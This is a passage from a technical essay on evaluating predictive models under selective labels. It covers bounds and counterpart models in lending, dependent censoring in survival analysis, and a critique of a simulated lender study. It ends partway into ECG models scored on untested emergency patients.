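Sensitivity is 450/(596 + k), where k is the number of the 120 who would have repaid, so it lies between 62.8% and 75.5%. The lender's observed sensitivity of 75.5% is the highest value its records allow, and it is correct only if none of the 120 would have repaid. The observed accuracy is correct if about 27 of them would have repaid, and the observed AUC if about 40 would, so the three scores cannot all be correct.

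Worst-case bounds assume nothing about how the lender chose, so they are often too wide to use. At the German bank described earlier, 169 of 9,780 applicants are known to have defaulted and 5,780 have no outcome, so the default rate among all applicants could be anything from 1.7% to 60.8%. In the example, the accuracy of approving group B lies between 66.6% and 78.6%, which overlaps most of the range for rejecting it. Rejecting is better if fewer than 69 of the 120 would repay. More labels gathered in the same way would give more precise estimates of the ends of these ranges but would not narrow the ranges. Narrower bounds require an assumption from outside the records, such as a limit on how much labelled and unlabelled applicants can differ.

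### A counterpart for every model

The 24-world is an instance of a theorem in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* (Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues, 2008). For any model that makes selection depend on the outcome and is fitted to incomplete data, there is always another model that makes selection depend only on recorded data and fits the observed data exactly as well.

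With a single outcome that is either recorded or missing, the proof is short. A fitted model has three parts:

- P(S = 1 | x), the chance of a label
- P(Y = 1 | x, S = 1), the outcome rate among labelled cases
- P(Y = 1 | x, S = 0), the outcome rate among unlabelled cases

Statisticians judge a model's fit by the likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the records. For an unlabelled case, the likelihood adds up the probabilities of all the outcomes the case might have had. Those probabilities sum to 1 whatever outcome rate the model assumes for unlabelled cases, so that rate doesn't affect the fit. An analyst can therefore replace it with the rate for labelled cases. Labelled and unlabelled cases with the same features then have the same outcome rate, so selection in the revised model depends only on recorded features.

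In group B, this changes the repayment rate among unlabelled cases from 0.7 to 0.2. Molenberghs and colleagues give a formula for tables of counts that divides the unlabelled cases in the same proportions as the labelled ones. Here it gives 120 × 6/30 = 24 repayments, so the 24-world is the counterpart of the 84-world and of every other world with these records. Only k = 24 makes selection in group B independent of the outcome, but the records fit all 121 possible values of k equally well.

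The paper applies the theorem to a survey that the Slovenian government ran a month before the plebiscite on independence from Yugoslavia. The government asked people whether they favoured independence and whether they would attend, because staying away counted as a no. Many answered "don't know". The share of effective yes votes is 69% if all the missing answers are filled in as no and 90% if they are filled in as yes.

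Leaving out everyone with a missing answer gives an estimate of 92.8%, which is above the upper bound and so cannot be right for the people surveyed. This method discards people who answered no to one question and have no recorded answer to the other, even though they count as a no whatever the missing answer would have been. Worst-case bounds can therefore rule out an estimate even when they are too wide to provide a useful one themselves.

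Nine models of the missing answers gave estimates from 74% to 89%. Four of them had enough parameters to reproduce the observed answers exactly, yet the two of these that the paper compares in detail filled in the missing answers very differently. The counterparts of all four that assume selection depends only on recorded data gave the same estimate, 89.2%, and the share in the plebiscite was 88.5%. Molenberghs and colleagues take this as support for making selection on recorded data the main analysis. But this is one survey, and only the vote showed which estimates were close. People unsure how to answer a pollster may also differ much less from other people than rejected borrowers differ from accepted ones.

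### Censored survival times

Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved a parallel result for survival data. He considered an animal exposed to several causes of death. Each cause has a potential survival time, the age at which it would kill the animal if it were the only risk. An experimenter observes only the shortest of these times and the cause it belongs to. The same mathematics describes censoring if one of the "causes" is leaving the study. Tsiatis proved that for any pattern in the records, some set of independent potential times would produce it exactly.

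His example has two times, which we can treat as death and departure from a study. With one of his choices of numbers, the probability that death would come after t₁ and departure after t₂ is:

exp(−0.1t₁ − 0.2t₂ − 0.02t₁t₂)

The last term links the two times, so patients who would live longest tend to leave early. If nobody left, 37% of patients would survive past time 10. An analyst who assumes the times are independent will calculate survival past time t as exp(−0.1t − 0.01t²), which is 14% at time 10. This model fits perfectly, because independent deaths at a rate of 0.1 + 0.02t and departures at a rate of 0.2 + 0.02t would produce the same records.

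Tsiatis remarked that researchers who assumed independence often ended their studies by expressing satisfaction at how well the calculated curves matched the data. His theorem implies that such a match does not confirm independence. Survival analysis also has its own worst-case bounds, which Bedford and Meilijson credit to Peterson in *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*.

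The usual score for a survival model is the C-index, a relative of the AUC. It is the share of comparable pairs of people in which the model gives the higher risk to the person whose event comes first. A pair is comparable only if the records show whose event came first, so censoring determines which pairs count.

In *Stop Chasing the C-index when Evaluating Survival Analysis Models*, Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2026) simulated datasets of 10,000 cases, about 70% of them censored, and strengthened the dependence between event and censoring times in steps. Because they had generated the event times, they could compute true scores. From independent censoring to the strongest dependence, a standard model's true C-index fell from 0.634 to 0.609, and its true Brier score, averaged over follow-up, rose from 0.084 to 0.245. The standard estimates of both scores became more biased as the dependence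 grew, and could improve while true performance got worse. They also surveyed 92 survival papers from 2023 to 2025 and judged that about 72% fell short in matching their measures to their aims, in dealing with censoring, or both.

One possible remedy is to assume a particular form of dependence and correct for it. Lillelund, Qi and Greiner (2025) do this in *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models* with a copula, a function that combines two separate distributions into a joint one. They tested the correction on 12 datasets in which they replaced the real event times with simulated ones. It reduced the average error of the Brier score by 12% to 16% compared with the usual weighting.

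However, the corrected score was sometimes much worse than the usual weighting at choosing between models. On data based on hospital records from the MIMIC-IV database, it found at least two of the three best models in 13 of 40 runs, compared with 33 for the usual weighting. Lillelund and colleagues acknowledge that real data cannot identify the true copula, because each person's records contain only the earlier of the two times. They recommend repeating an evaluation under several plausible copulas and strengths of dependence.

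In *The C-index illusion*, Da Silva and Alvares (2026) apply this approach to a published model of hard-drive failure. They vary the assumed dependence from none to the strongest level in the earlier simulation, because no test on the drive data can estimate it. They could avoid this difficulty at fixed horizons of up to three years, because no drive in their data was censored before then. The model predicted that 12.4% of drives would fail within 36 months, and 14.6% did.

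The lack of early censoring probably comes from how the original study selected its drives. According to da Silva and Alvares's reconstruction, the study included every failed drive but only healthy drives more than seven years old. This selection also raises the failure rate by leaving out younger working drives, so the 14.6% does not describe hard drives in general.

### What the records can and cannot check

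A lender can easily check whether features differ between labelled and unlabelled cases. In the example, all of group A has labels and only a fifth of group B does, so the lender's choices clearly depended on the group. But this is true in both worlds, so the lender can't use it to tell whether the 120 rejected applicants would have repaid at 70% or 20%.

The lender can partly check whether every kind of case has some chance of a label. The 30 loans to group B show that the group's chance was not zero. If another kind of applicant received no loans, the reason is harder to determine, particularly if few applied. If ten apply and the lender accepts each with a probability of 20%, it will still reject all ten about 11% of the time, so the lack of loans could reflect a strict rule or bad luck.

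Checking whether outcomes are independent of selection, given the features, would require the repayment rate of the unlabelled applicants. Ulichney and Coston call the independence assumption "not directly testable" and treat the chance of a label as only partly testable.

A lender can still have good reason to believe that the assumption holds, for instance if it used a scorecard to make every decision and kept all of the scorecard's inputs. The lender would know this from how it made the decisions, without looking at any repayments.

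### Tests based on Heckman's model

Heckman's two-stage method seems to contradict all this, because models of its kind estimate how strongly selection is related to the outcome and test whether the relationship is zero. Khan, Tamer and Yao (2025), in *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models*, write the version for yes-or-no outcomes as two rules. In lending terms:

- the lender grants the loan if a weighted sum of features exceeds U
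- the borrower repays if another weighted sum of features exceeds V

U stands for everything unrecorded that affects the decision, and V for everything unrecorded that affects repayment. If U and V are correlated, selection is related to the outcome. The traditional version assumes that U and V follow a joint normal distribution and tests whether their correlation is zero.

The test cannot work within group B because the model has three parameters (an acceptance rate, a repayment rate for the whole group and a correlation) and the records supply only two numbers. The lender accepted 20% of the group, and 20% of those it accepted repaid. A correlation of zero with a true repayment rate of 20% reproduces both numbers exactly, and so does a correlation of about −0.67 with a true rate of 60%.

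The test becomes possible when features vary, because the model then implies how the labelled repayment rate should change with the chance of acceptance. If the rate follows a different curve, the model accounts for the difference with a correlation between U and V. But the curve would also differ if, say, extra income helped repayment only up to a point. A model that allows only a weighted sum of features can represent that effect as selection.

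Molenberghs and colleagues argue that testing whether selection depends only on recorded data, against a specific alternative, is valid only if the alternative model is correct. The data can show only that the alternative fits what was observed. A counterpart model in which selection depends only on recorded data fits equally well, but it usually lies outside the standard families of models, so a test that compares models within one family leaves it out.

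Khan and colleagues drop the questionable assumption of a normal distribution and estimate the correction for selection from the data. But they keep the weighted sums and require U and V to be jointly independent of all the features. This independence fails if, for example, loan officers have private information about applicants in group B but not about those in group A.

Tsiatis's theorem has a similar exception. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (Heckman and Honoré, 1989) gives conditions under which the theorem no longer holds once features are added, for two families of models. In proportional hazards models, a feature multiplies the death rate by the same factor at every age, and in accelerated failure time models, it stretches or compresses the time until death. An analyst who assumes one of these families can identify the dependence between the potential times from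 the data, but the conclusion depends on that assumption being correct.

A test is better justified if a recorded variable affects selection but not the outcome. Suppose a bank randomly assigns applications to strict and lenient loan officers, who affect who gets a loan but not whether a borrower repays. If borrowers with the same features repay at different rates depending on the officer, selection cannot depend on recorded features alone. The Heckman-style model in Howe's simulation relied on such a variable.

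The proviso is also an assumption. If lenient officers also approve larger loans, their borrowers may default more often because they owe more. Repayment rates would then differ between lenient and strict officers even if selection depended only on recorded features. The bank would need to know how its officers set loan terms before it could treat the difference as evidence of selection on unrecorded features.

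## A simulated lender that never sees the outcomes of the applicants it rejects

In a simulation, the researcher generates every applicant's outcome and then hides some outcomes from the lender, so the true scores are available for comparison. Chien and colleagues used a simulation to study whether a lender's usual performance measures would reveal that its model wrongly rejects a whole group. They report that AUC, calibration and sharpness would all fail to reveal this. The AUC result mostly holds up, but the comparison behind the calibration and sharpness results can't test the claim.

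### Twelve periods of lending

In each of 12 periods, the simulated lender fits a logistic regression, with a penalty on large coefficients, to all the labelled cases it has collected so far. It then scores 100 new applicants, approves those whose predicted probability of repaying is above 0.5, and adds their outcomes to its training data. Chien and colleagues ran each version of the simulation ten times and averaged the results.

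The simulation uses eight data-generating processes, which are rules for producing applicants and outcomes. The basic one, "causal", has two features, x₁ and x₂, and a marker z that equals 1 for a group making up 15% of applicants. Repayment depends on x₁ + x₂ + z − 0.5, so members of the group are more likely to repay than other applicants with the same x₁ and x₂. The model uses x₁, x₂ and z, and could learn the right formula from representative data.

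The other processes change parts of this setup. In "causal_blind", belonging to the group has no effect on repayment. In "mixed_proxy", the model uses a stand-in for x₂ that does not itself affect repayment. In "gaming", neither of the model's ordinary features affects repayment. The eighth process, "german", has seven features and a different group.

Chien and colleagues gave the lender a faulty starting model by deleting every group member who repaid from the initial training data, leaving only those who defaulted. Without a penalty, logistic regression would push the group's coefficient towards minus infinity, because lowering it always improves the fit when nobody in the group repaid. The penalty keeps the coefficient finite, but it is still so low that the lender rejects nearly everyone in the group and therefore sees almost no new outcomes that could correct it.

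In the "causal" process, the lender approved 0.0% of the group's applications, while a comparison lender that started from data with nothing deleted approved 58.6%. Retraining did not help the first lender in any of the eight processes. This fits the counterexample in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, where retraining on accepted applicants moved the model further from the right answer.

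### The AUC goes up as the model gets worse

The results cover both lenders in every process.

| Process | Observed AUC, with deletion | True AUC, with deletion | Observed AUC, no deletion | True AUC, no deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| causal | 0.795 | 0.671 | 0.779 | 0.777 |
| causal_blind | 0.817 | 0.729 | 0.789 | 0.782 |
| causal_linked | 0.837 | 0.766 | 0.826 | 0.836 |
| causal_equal | 0.792 | 0.707 | 0.764 | 0.774 |
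| mixed_proxy | 0.799 | 0.679 | 0.782 | 0.776 |
| mixed_downstream | 0.813 | 0.697 | 0.799 | 0.802 |
| gaming | 0.805 | 0.697 | 0.794 | 0.799 |
| german | 0.740 | 0.572 | 0.704 | 0.678 |

With the deletion, the observed AUC is higher than the true AUC in all eight processes, by 0.07 to 0.17. Chien and colleagues emphasise this gap, but a lender has only the observed AUC, so it can't measure the gap. In every process, the deletion lowers the true AUC, by 0.05 to 0.11, and raises the observed AUC, by 0.01 to 0.04. Someone choosing between the models with and without the deletion by their observed AUCs would therefore pick the one with the lower true AUC all eight times.

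The observed AUC rises because the labelled cases have become easier to rank, as with the mostly easy cases in the simulation by Corbin and colleagues. After the deletion, every group member in the initial data is a defaulter, and the marker z identifies them all, so the model can easily rank them below the repayers. The group's repayers, whom the model would have ranked too low, are missing from the data.

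The size of the rise is less certain than its direction. Chien and colleagues also report three examples based on the "causal" process, in which the undamaged lender's observed AUC is 0.795, 0.774 and 0.756, while its true AUC is 0.756 each time. That spread is wider than the rise of 0.016 for "causal" in the table. A rise in all eight processes is harder to attribute to chance, although the processes share too much of their design to be eight independent tests.

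In the columns without the deletion, the observed and true AUCs differ by 0.01 or less in seven processes and by 0.026 in "german". This lender still has selective labels, because it approves only about a third of applicants in most processes and never learns what the others would have done. Selective labelling alone therefore produced almost no gap here. The large gaps required a faulty starting sample, and selective labelling then stopped the lender from correcting the fault.

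*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites this study, along with an earlier paper, for the finding that evaluating credit models on approved applicants systematically misrepresents their accuracy on all applicants. The simulation supports the narrower claim that such an evaluation can miss a serious error already present in the model.

### Other ways to start with a faulty model

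Chien and colleagues describe four ways persistent rejection can arise, including this deletion. In another, the lender changes its approval rule once, in the first period, by adjusting the model's intercept. Every later model rejects the whole group, even though the overall approval rate stays similar. The observed AUC is higher than for a lender that made no such change (0.790 compared with 0.774), but the true AUC is lower (0.638 compared with 0.756).

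In a third example, the feature x₁ averages −5 instead of 0 for group members in the initial data, with a standard deviation of 1. This might represent a change in how the lender measures income for one kind of applicant, though a shift of five standard deviations is very large. The later models again reject the whole group. Without the shift, the observed and true AUC are both 0.756. With it, the observed AUC rises to 0.787 while the true AUC falls to 0.614.

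These two examples show that the result doesn't depend on deleting repayers. But each is a single illustration of the same process, and Chien and colleagues did not repeat them for the other seven processes.

The fourth route is label noise, illustrated by a hand-worked example with 400 people. Among group members with a favourable feature, 70 out of 100 repay, but the records wrongly show 40% of those repayments as defaults. The file then contains only 42 repayments out of 100, so a model that approves anyone more likely than not to repay turns these people down. The true AUC drops from 0.826 to 0.738, but the observed AUC is 0.500 with or without the noise.

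### Two meanings of "observed"

The observed AUC of 0.500 is below the true AUC, unlike in the other results, because Chien and colleagues define observed AUC differently in the label-noise example. They calculate it only on people the model approves. The model outputs a yes or no, so all the approved people tie, and an AUC made up entirely of ties is 0.5 however good the model is.

The paper gives the same definition when it discusses the main results, describing the observed AUC as "only considering the points assigned positive predictions". Earlier, it says the observed AUC is calculated on the training data collected over time. Those data include the initial sample, which contains people the model would reject, so the two definitions can give very different values.

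In the 400-case population from the section on accuracy and ranking scores, the correct model has an AUC of 0.825 on everyone but only 0.70 on the 200 people above the threshold of 0.5, because their predictions span a narrower range. If Chien and colleagues had used only approved applicants in the main experiment, the undamaged lender's observed AUC should have been well below its true AUC. The two AUCs nearly match in every process, so the figures almost certainly come from the training data.

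On that reading, the observed AUC is calculated on the same cases that the lender used to fit the model, so overfitting can make it too high. This is probably a minor problem here, because the undamaged lender's scores are calculated the same way and are still close to the true values. The largest discrepancy, 0.026, is in the seven-feature "german" process, where overfitting should be worst.

The definition matters more to anyone applying the result, because many real lenders have no unscreened initial sample and can check a model only on people whom an earlier model or loan officer approved. Range restriction would then lower their observed AUC while the missing repayers would raise it, and the simulation doesn't show which effect would be larger.

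Several approval rates in the text also differ from those in the results table:

- The text puts approvals from the affected group at 0% in every process when the lender starts with the deletion. The table has 0.0% in two processes and up to 2.7% in the others.
- The text gives an approval rate above 58% for the undamaged lender. The table has rates from 33.5% to 65.5%, and four of the eight are below 58%.
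- For "mixed_proxy", the text compares 0.4% with 65.5%. Those are the figures for "gaming", and the correct ones are 0.3% and 59.8%.

None of these slips changes the direction of a result, but anyone quoting an approval rate should take it from the table.

### How unusual the deletion is

In the earlier sections, r is the chance that a positive case has a label divided by the chance that a negative case has one. In group B of the 1,000-applicant example, r is one sixth. Deleting all of a group's repayers makes r zero.

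Past lending would rarely produce such data. Loan officers try to pick people who will repay, so if they have any skill, the repayers in a group should be more likely than the defaulters to get a label. Chance is also an unlikely cause. If 55% of a group would repay and the lender picks 15 members at random for loans, the probability that all 15 default is about 6 in a million.

Chien and colleagues motivate the deletion with redlining, the practice by which American lenders refused loans in neighbourhoods they associated with Black residents. But a lender that refused everyone in a group would have no records of repayment or default for its members, so penalised logistic regression would give the group marker no weight. The lender would then score members on x₁ and x₂ alone and approve some of them, and their outcomes would begin to correct the model. For the simulated lender to keep rejecting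 the group, its initial training data must include the group's defaulters and none of its repayers.

Deleting only some of the group's repayers would have a much weaker effect. By the Bayes' rule argument used earlier for calibration, keeping a random share r of them multiplies the group's recorded odds of repayment by r, which adds log r to the group's coefficient. Suppose the "causal" formula gives the log-odds of repayment, with z equal to 0 outside the group, so the correct coefficient is 1. Deleting half the repayers lowers it to about 0.31, which still favours the group. Deleting 90% lowers it to about −1.3, but members with high values of x₁ and x₂ would still get loans, and their repayments would raise the coefficient in later periods. The simulated lender probably rejects the whole group permanently only because nearly all of its repayers were deleted.

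An alert lender might also notice an odd pattern in its own files: every member of the group defaulted in the initial data, and the lender approved almost none of them afterward. It can see this without knowing any of the missing outcomes. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (2025) describes a way to find people who would get the same prediction whatever changes they made to the features within their control. The method requires only the model and a description of the region to search, such as upper and lower limits on each feature. The paper warns that checking only the people in a dataset can miss someone in the region whose prediction is fixed.

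So a lender can discover that it always rejects a group. Chien and colleagues' description of the problem as "difficult to detect" applies only to whether those rejections are mistaken.

### Random approvals and advice to rejected applicants

The study also tests ways to get labels from the rejected group. In one version, the lender approves 1% of rejected applicants at random, and people it has rejected reapply in later periods. In the "causal" process, this raises the true AUC from 0.671 to 0.738 and lowers the observed AUC from 0.795 to 0.783, so the gap shrinks from 0.124 to 0.045. The true AUC improves in every process.

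The stated random approval rate of 1% does not fit the paper's counts. In the "causal_blind" process, the lender with no safeguard rejects about 70 of every 100 new applicants, or about 845 over 12 periods. If they all keep reapplying and 1% are randomly approved each period, about 790 should still be without a loan at the end. The paper reports 428. A rate of 10% per period would leave about 455, and six other processes show a similar pattern. The improvement may therefore be what a lender would get by approving a tenth of rejected applicants each period, which would be far more expensive than approving 1%.

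In the "german" process, random approvals appear to raise the true AUC from 0.572 to 0.986, but the undamaged lender reaches only 0.678 with the same features. A few extra labels should not make a model so much better than one that started from representative data. Those runs probably contain an error or used a different population, so the evidence for random approval comes from the other seven processes.

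Chien and colleagues also tried favouring applicants with the lowest predictions for approval. This worked better than uniform random approval in five processes, where the faulty model had scored the group far too low. It barely helped in "causal_blind" and "causal_equal", where approvals from the group reached only 1.2%, compared with about 12% under uniform random approval.

Another safeguard is recourse, which means telling rejected applicants what they could change to get approved. The simulation assumes that every applicant follows the advice and reapplies. In the "causal" process, the lender then approves 41.6% of applications from the group, and the changes raise applicants' actual probability of repaying by 21.7 percentage points on average. In "gaming", where the advice concerns features that do not affect repayment, the gain is 3.2 points. In "german", following the advice makes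 applicants 32 points less likely to repay.

Recourse also fails when nobody can make the required change. When x₁ had a maximum of 1.5, applicants from the group could raise it enough to get a loan, and their outcomes corrected the model. When the maximum was 1, none could, and the lender kept rejecting the group. Combining recourse with random approvals gave the group its highest approval rate in seven of the eight processes, including 53.0% in "causal".

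### Miscalibration area and group calibration

An appendix to the study extends the claim from AUC to measures of uncertainty. Chien and colleagues took these measures from a software library. Chung, Char and colleagues (2021) describe the library in *Uncertainty Toolbox* as a tool for regression, where the outcome is a continuous quantity such as temperature. They note that other libraries deal with classification, where the outcome is a category such as repaid or defaulted.

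Miscalibration area checks whether a model's prediction intervals contain as many outcomes as they should. The model gives each case a predicted mean and a standard deviation, and the software treats the prediction as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. For each proportion p between 0 and 1, it builds the central interval that ought to contain the outcome with probability p. It then counts the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals, written p_obs(p). The miscalibration area is the area between this curve and the diagonal:

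miscalibration area = ∫ |p_obs(p) − p| dp, for p from 0 to 1

A perfect score is 0, which means that the expected share of outcomes falls within each range, such as 68% within one standard deviation of the prediction and 95% within two. *Uncertainty Quantification Using Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction* (2020) points out that a model can be overconfident about half of its cases, underconfident about the other half, and still score 0.

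Adversarial group calibration is meant to catch errors that cancel in this way. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) defines it as approximate calibration in every subset of the population above a chosen minimum size. If the minimum is 10%, a model that is badly wrong about a particular 15% of applicants fails this test.

A dataset has too many subsets to check them all, so the software checks a sample. Chung and colleagues describe ten group sizes, from 1% to 100% of the test data. For each size, the program draws 20 groups at random and keeps the largest calibration error. It repeats this several times and averages the results for each size. The documentation for Uncertainty Toolbox's *metrics_calibration module* gives 10 groups as the default, which users can change.

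Chien and colleagues calculated the miscalibration area on the training data and on new, unselected applicants, then subtracted the second from the first. They report the differences for seven processes, leaving out "german", under each of eight lending policies. All 56 differences lie between −0.014 and 0.016. They also report little difference in sharpness or adversarial group calibration error, and conclude that uncertainty measures do not easily reveal persistent rejection.

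Even if the numbers are correct, they don't support that conclusion. If a measure has the same value on the training data and on the population, the observed score is accurate and nothing is hidden. The results would show that a failure is hard to detect if the damaged and undamaged lenders had similar observed scores but different true scores. The AUC results fit this pattern, but the appendix reports only differences between training data and new data.

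Those differences do not distinguish the two lenders. Their absolute values average 0.005 for the lender with the deletion and 0.008 for the one without it. Chien and colleagues also think the heat map suggests slightly better calibration in training than in deployment. For the lender with the deletion, four of the seven differences are in that direction and three are in the opposite one, as one would expect from noise.

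### Why the uncertainty comparison cannot work

The most serious problem is that the comparison never tests the lender's model on the population. For each dataset, Chien and colleagues made training, validation and test splits and fitted a new uncertainty model. The model they checked on the new applicants had therefore learned from new applicants, including members of the rejected group who repaid, so it did not have the fault the comparison was supposed to reveal.

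In the 1,000-applicant example, the lender's model has an expected calibration error of 0 on the labelled cases and 0.06 on the whole population. A model refitted to the outcomes of all 1,000 applicants would have an error of 0 on the population. Comparing each model's error on the data it was fitted to therefore gives a difference of 0 and leaves out the lender's error of 0.06 on the population.

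The same refitting affects the result for sharpness, which is calculated without outcomes. The units are also somewhat uncertain, because Chien and colleagues define sharpness as the average predicted variance, whereas the software averages standard deviations.

The software also compares repayment, a yes-or-no outcome, with a Gaussian distribution. Suppose the model predicts a 0.9 probability of repayment, so the predicted standard deviation is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. An applicant who repays is 0.1 from the prediction, or a third of a standard deviation, and one who defaults is three standard deviations away. If the prediction is exactly right, 90% of these applicants repay and are therefore within a third of a standard deviation. A Gaussian distribution has 26% of outcomes in that range, and the software counts the difference as miscalibration.

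The table shows the measure applied to the 1,000-applicant example, with √(f(1 − f)) as the standard deviation for a prediction f. Lower is better in both score columns.

| Model | Cases | Expected calibration error | Miscalibration area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model (0.2 for group B) | Labelled | 0 | 0.103 |
| Trained model (0.2 for group B) | Whole population | 0.060 | 0.080 |
| Correct model (0.6 for group B) | Whole population | 0 | 0.091 |

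The trained model gets its better score on the population, even though it is wrong about group B there. It also beats the correct model there, because its errors on group B happen to offset part of the mismatch between two-valued outcomes and a bell curve. Estimating standard deviations separately, as in the appendix, could change the numbers but would not remove the mismatch.

Random groups don't help much in finding a particular group that the model treats badly. Suppose 150 of the 1,000 people in a test set are from group B. A random sample of 120 people (12%) would include 18 members of group B on average, and the highest number in 20 such samples would be about 25. Ignoring chance variation in the outcomes, an error of 0.40 in group B would appear as an error of roughly 0.08 in that sample, compared with 0.06 in the full test set. Testing under the stricter definition would reveal the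 error of 0.40, because group B is one of the subsets it covers.

The measure can be useful for other errors. Chung and colleagues trained four networks on an invented curve with noise that varied along its length. One network had the second-lowest average calibration error, but two of the others did better on small random groups. The outcome was continuous, and the researchers knew its true distribution at every point.

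Dilution matters less than the refitting. An error confined to 15% of applicants contributes only 15% of its size to an average, so a lender could overlook it. But suppose the damaged model predicts 0.10, on average, for those applicants, and 55% of them repay. The population's expected calibration error would then be at least 0.15 × 0.45, or about 0.07, more than four times the largest difference in the heat map. A suitable measure, applied to the lender's own model, should have detected an error of that size.

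The appendix therefore provides almost no evidence about calibration either way. Chien and colleagues may well be right that a lender's calibration checks would look normal, but the support for that claim comes from how training works.

### A better test

A new simulation could keep the lender that retrains on its own approvals, which is the useful part of this one, and score a single fixed model on two samples. One would contain labelled cases held out of training, and the other would be a representative sample of applicants whose outcomes only the researcher knows. Expected calibration error and the Brier score suit a yes-or-no outcome better than miscalibration area. The researcher should also name the affected group and report calibration within it.

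The representative sample has to be large. Among 100 new applicants, about 15 belong to the group, and the standard error of their repayment rate is around 13 percentage points. A sample of 10,000 applicants would include about 1,500 from the group and reduce the standard error to 1.3 points.

Kozodoi and colleagues have already built much of this simulation. Their lender starts with no repayment records, so it ranks the first batch of applicants by a strong feature, such as a credit bureau score, and accepts the highest-ranked. It then trains a model on the accepted applicants, uses it to choose from the next batch, and repeats this for 500 rounds. The researchers ran 100 trials and scored each model on accepted applicants and on a representative sample.

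The gaps were large, even though the selection depended only on recorded features and nobody had deleted any repayers. The AUC estimated from accepted applicants was off by 0.192 on average, and the Brier score by 0.075. The lender estimated a default rate of 1.4% among the safest 20% to 40% of applicants, while the true rate was about 21%.

The undamaged lender in Chien and colleagues' simulation had almost no gap under the same kind of selection, most likely because it began with a representative sample that stayed in the data used to train it and to calculate its observed AUC. The lender in Kozodoi and colleagues' simulation never had such a sample. They also assume that only 30% of applicants are good risks, so their gaps may be much larger than those in ordinary consumer lending.

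Replacing the deletion with their method of adding hidden information would make the simulation more realistic. They generate three features but let the model use only two, then override a chosen percentage of its decisions using the third. Raising the percentage gradually shifts the simulation from selection on recorded features to selection tied to the outcome. In their runs, the estimated default rate was too low by about 0.21 on average, with a clear gap at every level of overriding. They did not examine sharpness or calibration within a group. A combined study could measure these, and could also vary the group's size and the strength of the selection to find out when a lender stops correcting itself.

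The researcher could also test detection directly by copying the lender's files after a run with a wrongly rejected group and changing only the hidden outcomes, so that every unlabelled member of the group would have defaulted. The original and the copy would have identical records, like the 84-world and the 24-world, but the lender's rejections would be wrong only in the original. The researcher could then give the lender one more piece of information at a time, such as the results of 20 randomly approved loans to the group, and record how many pieces it needs to tell the two versions apart.

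## Studies that could examine the unlabelled cases

Researchers can learn something about real unlabelled cases by following those people for a different outcome (as in studies of heart disease), by granting some loans without screening (as in studies of consumer credit), or by asking experts what would have happened (as in studies of cardiac arrest).

### Patients who never had the heart test

Schubert and colleagues used records from the emergency department of an urban academic hospital. The records link each patient's electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity, to later tests, treatment and illness. After 2,437 visits, the patient had cardiac catheterisation (an invasive examination of the coronary arteries) within ten days. In another 65,854, doctors ordered neither catheterisation nor a stress test.

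The researchers took three ECG foundation models, networks already trained on large collections of traces, and trained them further on the catheterised patients. The label was revascularisation (a stent or bypass operation) within ten days, which followed 32.7% of these visits. Untested patients have no such label, so the researchers checked predictions for them against major adverse cardiovascular events in the next 30 days, which followed 12.7% of visits, and against deaths.

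| Model | AUROC for revascularisation, catheterised patients | AUROC for cardiac events, untested patients | AUROC for death, untested patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-MEM | 0.770 | 0.478 | 0.442 |
| ECGFounder | 0.745 | 0.422 | 0.396 |
| ECGFlow | 0.740 | 0.381 | 0.387 |

All three models ranked untested patients worse than chance, which would score 0.5. An AUROC of 0.381 means that in about 62% of pairs, the model gave the higher risk to the patient who had no cardiac event. A hospital that evaluated the models only on its catheterised patients would have found all three fairly good.

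### How a normal trace comes to look dangerous

Some forms of acute coronary syndrome may not leave a clear mark on the ECG, particularly unstable angina, in which blood flow to the heart falls without detectable damage to the muscle. When a trace looks normal, doctors usually order catheterisation only if something else worries them, such as the patient's symptoms or a blood test. The model's input includes the trace but not the symptoms. Catheterised patients with normal traces are therefore often ill, and a model trained on catheterised patients learns to treat normal traces as a danger sign. Most untested patients with normal traces are well, because nothing else about them worried the doctor.

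The simulation from the section on calibration illustrates this with numbers. Suppose the form of the disease that the ECG cannot show causes 70% of all cases. Among 1,000 simulated patients with the safest-looking trace, 318 then have this invisible form and 34 have the visible one. Doctors test 259 of the 318, because most of them show other signs of illness, but only 92 of the other 682. Of the 351 tested patients, 264 (75%) are ill, compared with 88 (14%) of the 649 untested patients.

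At the other extreme, doctors test 90% of patients with the most alarming trace whether or not they show other signs. Being tested then says nothing more about the patient, and the risk is the same in both groups. The formulas in the study give these risks along the whole range:

| ECG signal (0 looks safest, 1 most alarming) | Risk among tested patients | Risk among untested patients |
|---|---|---|
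| 0 | 75% | 14% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 54% | 39% |
| 1 | 56% | 56% |

A score equal to the middle column is exactly right for every tested patient, but its AUC among untested patients is 0.38. When Schubert and colleagues moved gradually from random testing to this targeted rule, the AUC fell below 0.5 about 60% of the way along. Under the fully targeted rule, it fell below 0.5 once the invisible form made up roughly 35% to 40% of the disease. The ranking reversed only when selective testing and invisible disease were both present.

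The simulation explains the reversal better than it explains why nobody would notice it. By the same formulas, the score's AUC among tested patients is only about 0.54, so an evaluator would find it perfectly calibrated but nearly useless for ranking. The hospital models, by contrast, had AUCs of 0.74 or more among patients with labels.

The researchers also tried to correct the score by weighting tested patients to resemble untested ones. Weights based on the ECG signal left the AUC at 0.378, because patients with the same trace all received the same weight. Weights based on the true chance of being tested, which also depended on signs that only the doctor saw, raised it to 0.638. Training only on the visible form of the disease did the same, but the Brier score was worse (0.214 against 0.183) because the model left out the risk from the invisible form.

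### How much of the fall comes from selection

Revascularisation and cardiac events are different outcomes, so the fall from 0.740 to 0.381 reflects a change in outcome as well as a change in patients. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that a cardiac event is only a proxy for a missed diagnosis. Some missed cases cause no event within 30 days, and some events have other causes.

A second set of models in the same paper allows a fairer comparison. The researchers trained each model to predict a different diagnosis from ECGs from a hospital in Chongqing, China, where every patient in the dataset had angiography. They then scored the models on the emergency department patients, using cardiac events as the outcome in both groups.

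| Diagnosis the model learned | Revascularisation, catheterised | Cardiac events, catheterised | Cardiac events, untested |
|---|---|---|---|
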